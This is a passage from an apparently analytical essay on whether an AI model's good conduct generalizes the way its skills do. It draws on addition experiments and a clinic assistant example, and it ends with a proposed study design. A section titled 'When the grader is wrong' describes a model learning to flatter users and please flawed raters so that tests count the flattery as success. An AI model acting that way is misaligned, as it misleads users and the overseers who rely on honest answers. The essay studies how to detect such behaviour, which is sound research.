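A forecaster can accept the whole argument and still make useful predictions, because a forecast needs only a probable rule. Suppose someone thinks a learner is equally likely to add correctly forever or to start making mistakes at some number from 1 to 1,000, with each starting point equally likely. After correct answers for every number up to 56, the chance that the learner never makes mistakes is still only about 51%. But the chance that the mistakes start at 57 is about one in 1,900, so the forecaster can be quite sure of the next case while remaining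 unsure of the rule.

This reply depends on knowing which rules are probable, and real networks aren't equally likely to start failing at every input length. Barman and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on sums of numbers up to 30 digits long. It got 98.6% right within that range, 13.6% with one or two more digits, and 2.3% with three or four more. A forecaster should therefore expect accuracy to drop at the edge of the training range. Marking each digit's position reduced the drop in a smaller model but did not remove it, raising accuracy from 0% to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer than those it had trained on.

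A correct answer was also weak evidence that the model had followed the intended procedure. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an explicit step-by-step rule for addition. The model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but carried out the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. The researchers describe their tests as deliberately narrow.

Counting digits shows whether an addition problem is longer than those a model was trained on. For the clinic's warning rule, nobody knows which feature of a conversation corresponds to length. It could be the number of rules that apply, the persistence of the person writing, or something nobody has considered. Not knowing this seems a more serious problem for forecasting than the skeptic's general point, and experiments could help identify the feature.

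### When the grader is wrong

The arguments for transfer assume that training rewarded the right behavior. An answer key for sums is reliable, but people's judgments of conduct contain errors, and the model learns from those errors too. If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, a model that has learned to please will score higher than a candid one. Training then selects the wrong model even in the settings the developer covered, and covering more settings extends the error to them.

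Errors of ability also tend to be discovered eventually. If a model miscalculates the load on a bridge, the design fails in simulation, and the model can go back and look for the mistake. A model that has come to favor flattery gets no comparable signal that its preference is wrong. It would try to change only if it already wanted the values its developers intended. This is a good reason to doubt that good conduct will generalize as reliably as general ability does, even if both depend on coverage in the same way.

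The objection bears more on training than on forecasting. If graders reliably reward flattery, a forecaster who knows this can predict flattery in new settings too. But the developer's tests may use the same kind of grader and count the flattery as success. Outside evidence can help detect this. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait-trained model also improved on HealthBench, which scores medical answers against physician-written criteria, so its gains did not come only from pleasing the graders used in training. The clinic could check whether the people the assistant told to seek help needed it, and review some conversations in which it gave no warning.

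### Caution in unfamiliar situations

If no training set can cover every combination, an AI system could learn to recognize unfamiliar situations and either ask a person or take a safe default action. This would reduce the need for both complete coverage and constant supervision.

An unfamiliar combination is hard to recognize when all its parts are familiar. A detector that looks for strange words or topics would not flag the sister's text. Nearly every message is also new in some trivial way, so the detector has to pick out the differences that matter, and that ability must itself generalize.

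False alarms would also take up staff time. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, five of which involve a dangerous new combination, and the detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Staff would get about 54 flagged messages a day, four or five of them dangerous. They could review that many during office hours, but the sister writes at night.

Choosing a safe default also requires a judgment about values. Stopping may be safe for a robot arm, but if the sister gets silence or a refusal, her brother could die. When someone describes a serious symptom, a sensible default for the clinic would be to alert a nurse on duty and tell the person to call an ambulance, without disclosing anything from the record. The developer would have to choose this default in advance and test it in every language and channel. Verifying one default in many situations is still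 easier than verifying the right reply to each.

### Which findings have direct tests

Researchers have tested some of the predictions that follow from work on skills, but rarely under comparable conditions.

| Finding about skills | Prediction for dispositions | Direct test on dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the parts leaves the combination open | Single-rule tests don't show what a model does in a conflict | Yes. Models that nearly always did a task alone often failed when instructions conflicted |
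| New kinds of combination help more than further examples of old ones | Varied safety training carries further than more training in chat | Partly. Adding irrelevant tools to the training helped modestly |
| Effects of separate parts often add | Separate scores for goals and harms forecast choices between them | Yes, but Jaipersaud and Creager tested one model |
| Skills trained apart can fail together | Rules trained apart can fail in the same reply | Partly. Merging two safety-trained copies of a small model nearly erased one ability |
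| Some new combinations have the same answer as old ones | A model can pass a new dilemma because it matches one from training | Partly. Training on near-copies of a test didn't improve a broader audit |
| Accuracy collapses just past the trained length | Good conduct may stop abruptly at some limit of its training | No controlled test of where such a limit lies |

### An experiment that could decide

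A direct comparison would train the same model on skills and on values with the same coverage. Researchers would start from an open model whose pretraining text is public, so they could check which combinations already appear in that text. They would choose three sets of six checkable skills, such as edits to a customer record, and three sets of six values, such as privacy and candor.

The six components in each set form 15 possible pairs. Copies of the model would train on every component alone and on 5, 8 or 11 of the pairs, then be tested on the remaining pairs. The training pairs would be chosen so that they connect all six components. With five training runs for each condition, this takes 90 models. The study of 66 values trained 460 single-value copies, so training 90 is feasible.

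Before training, a panel of people would write the intended reply to each conflict of values. The researchers would score the model's replies as correct or incorrect only where nearly everyone on the panel agreed. For the other conflicts, they would only predict what the model does. They would take some test messages from real conversations and repeat the most severe conflicts thousands of times to catch rare failures.

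The researchers would fit a curve to the skills data alone, relating the number of trained pairs to success on untrained ones, and publish it as their forecast for values before grading any value conflict. They would also fit an additive model to the trained pairs in each set and record how well it predicted the untrained ones. Results will differ among the three sets of skills. If the results for values fall within that range on both measures, findings about skills carry over, at least for this model.

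Values might need only 5 pairs where skills need 11, which would suggest that pretraining had already supplied many of the combinations. Or success on values might be equally low with 5 pairs and with 11. In that case, covering more pairs would waste the developer's effort, and the researchers should next check whether their six labels correspond to anything the model had learned.
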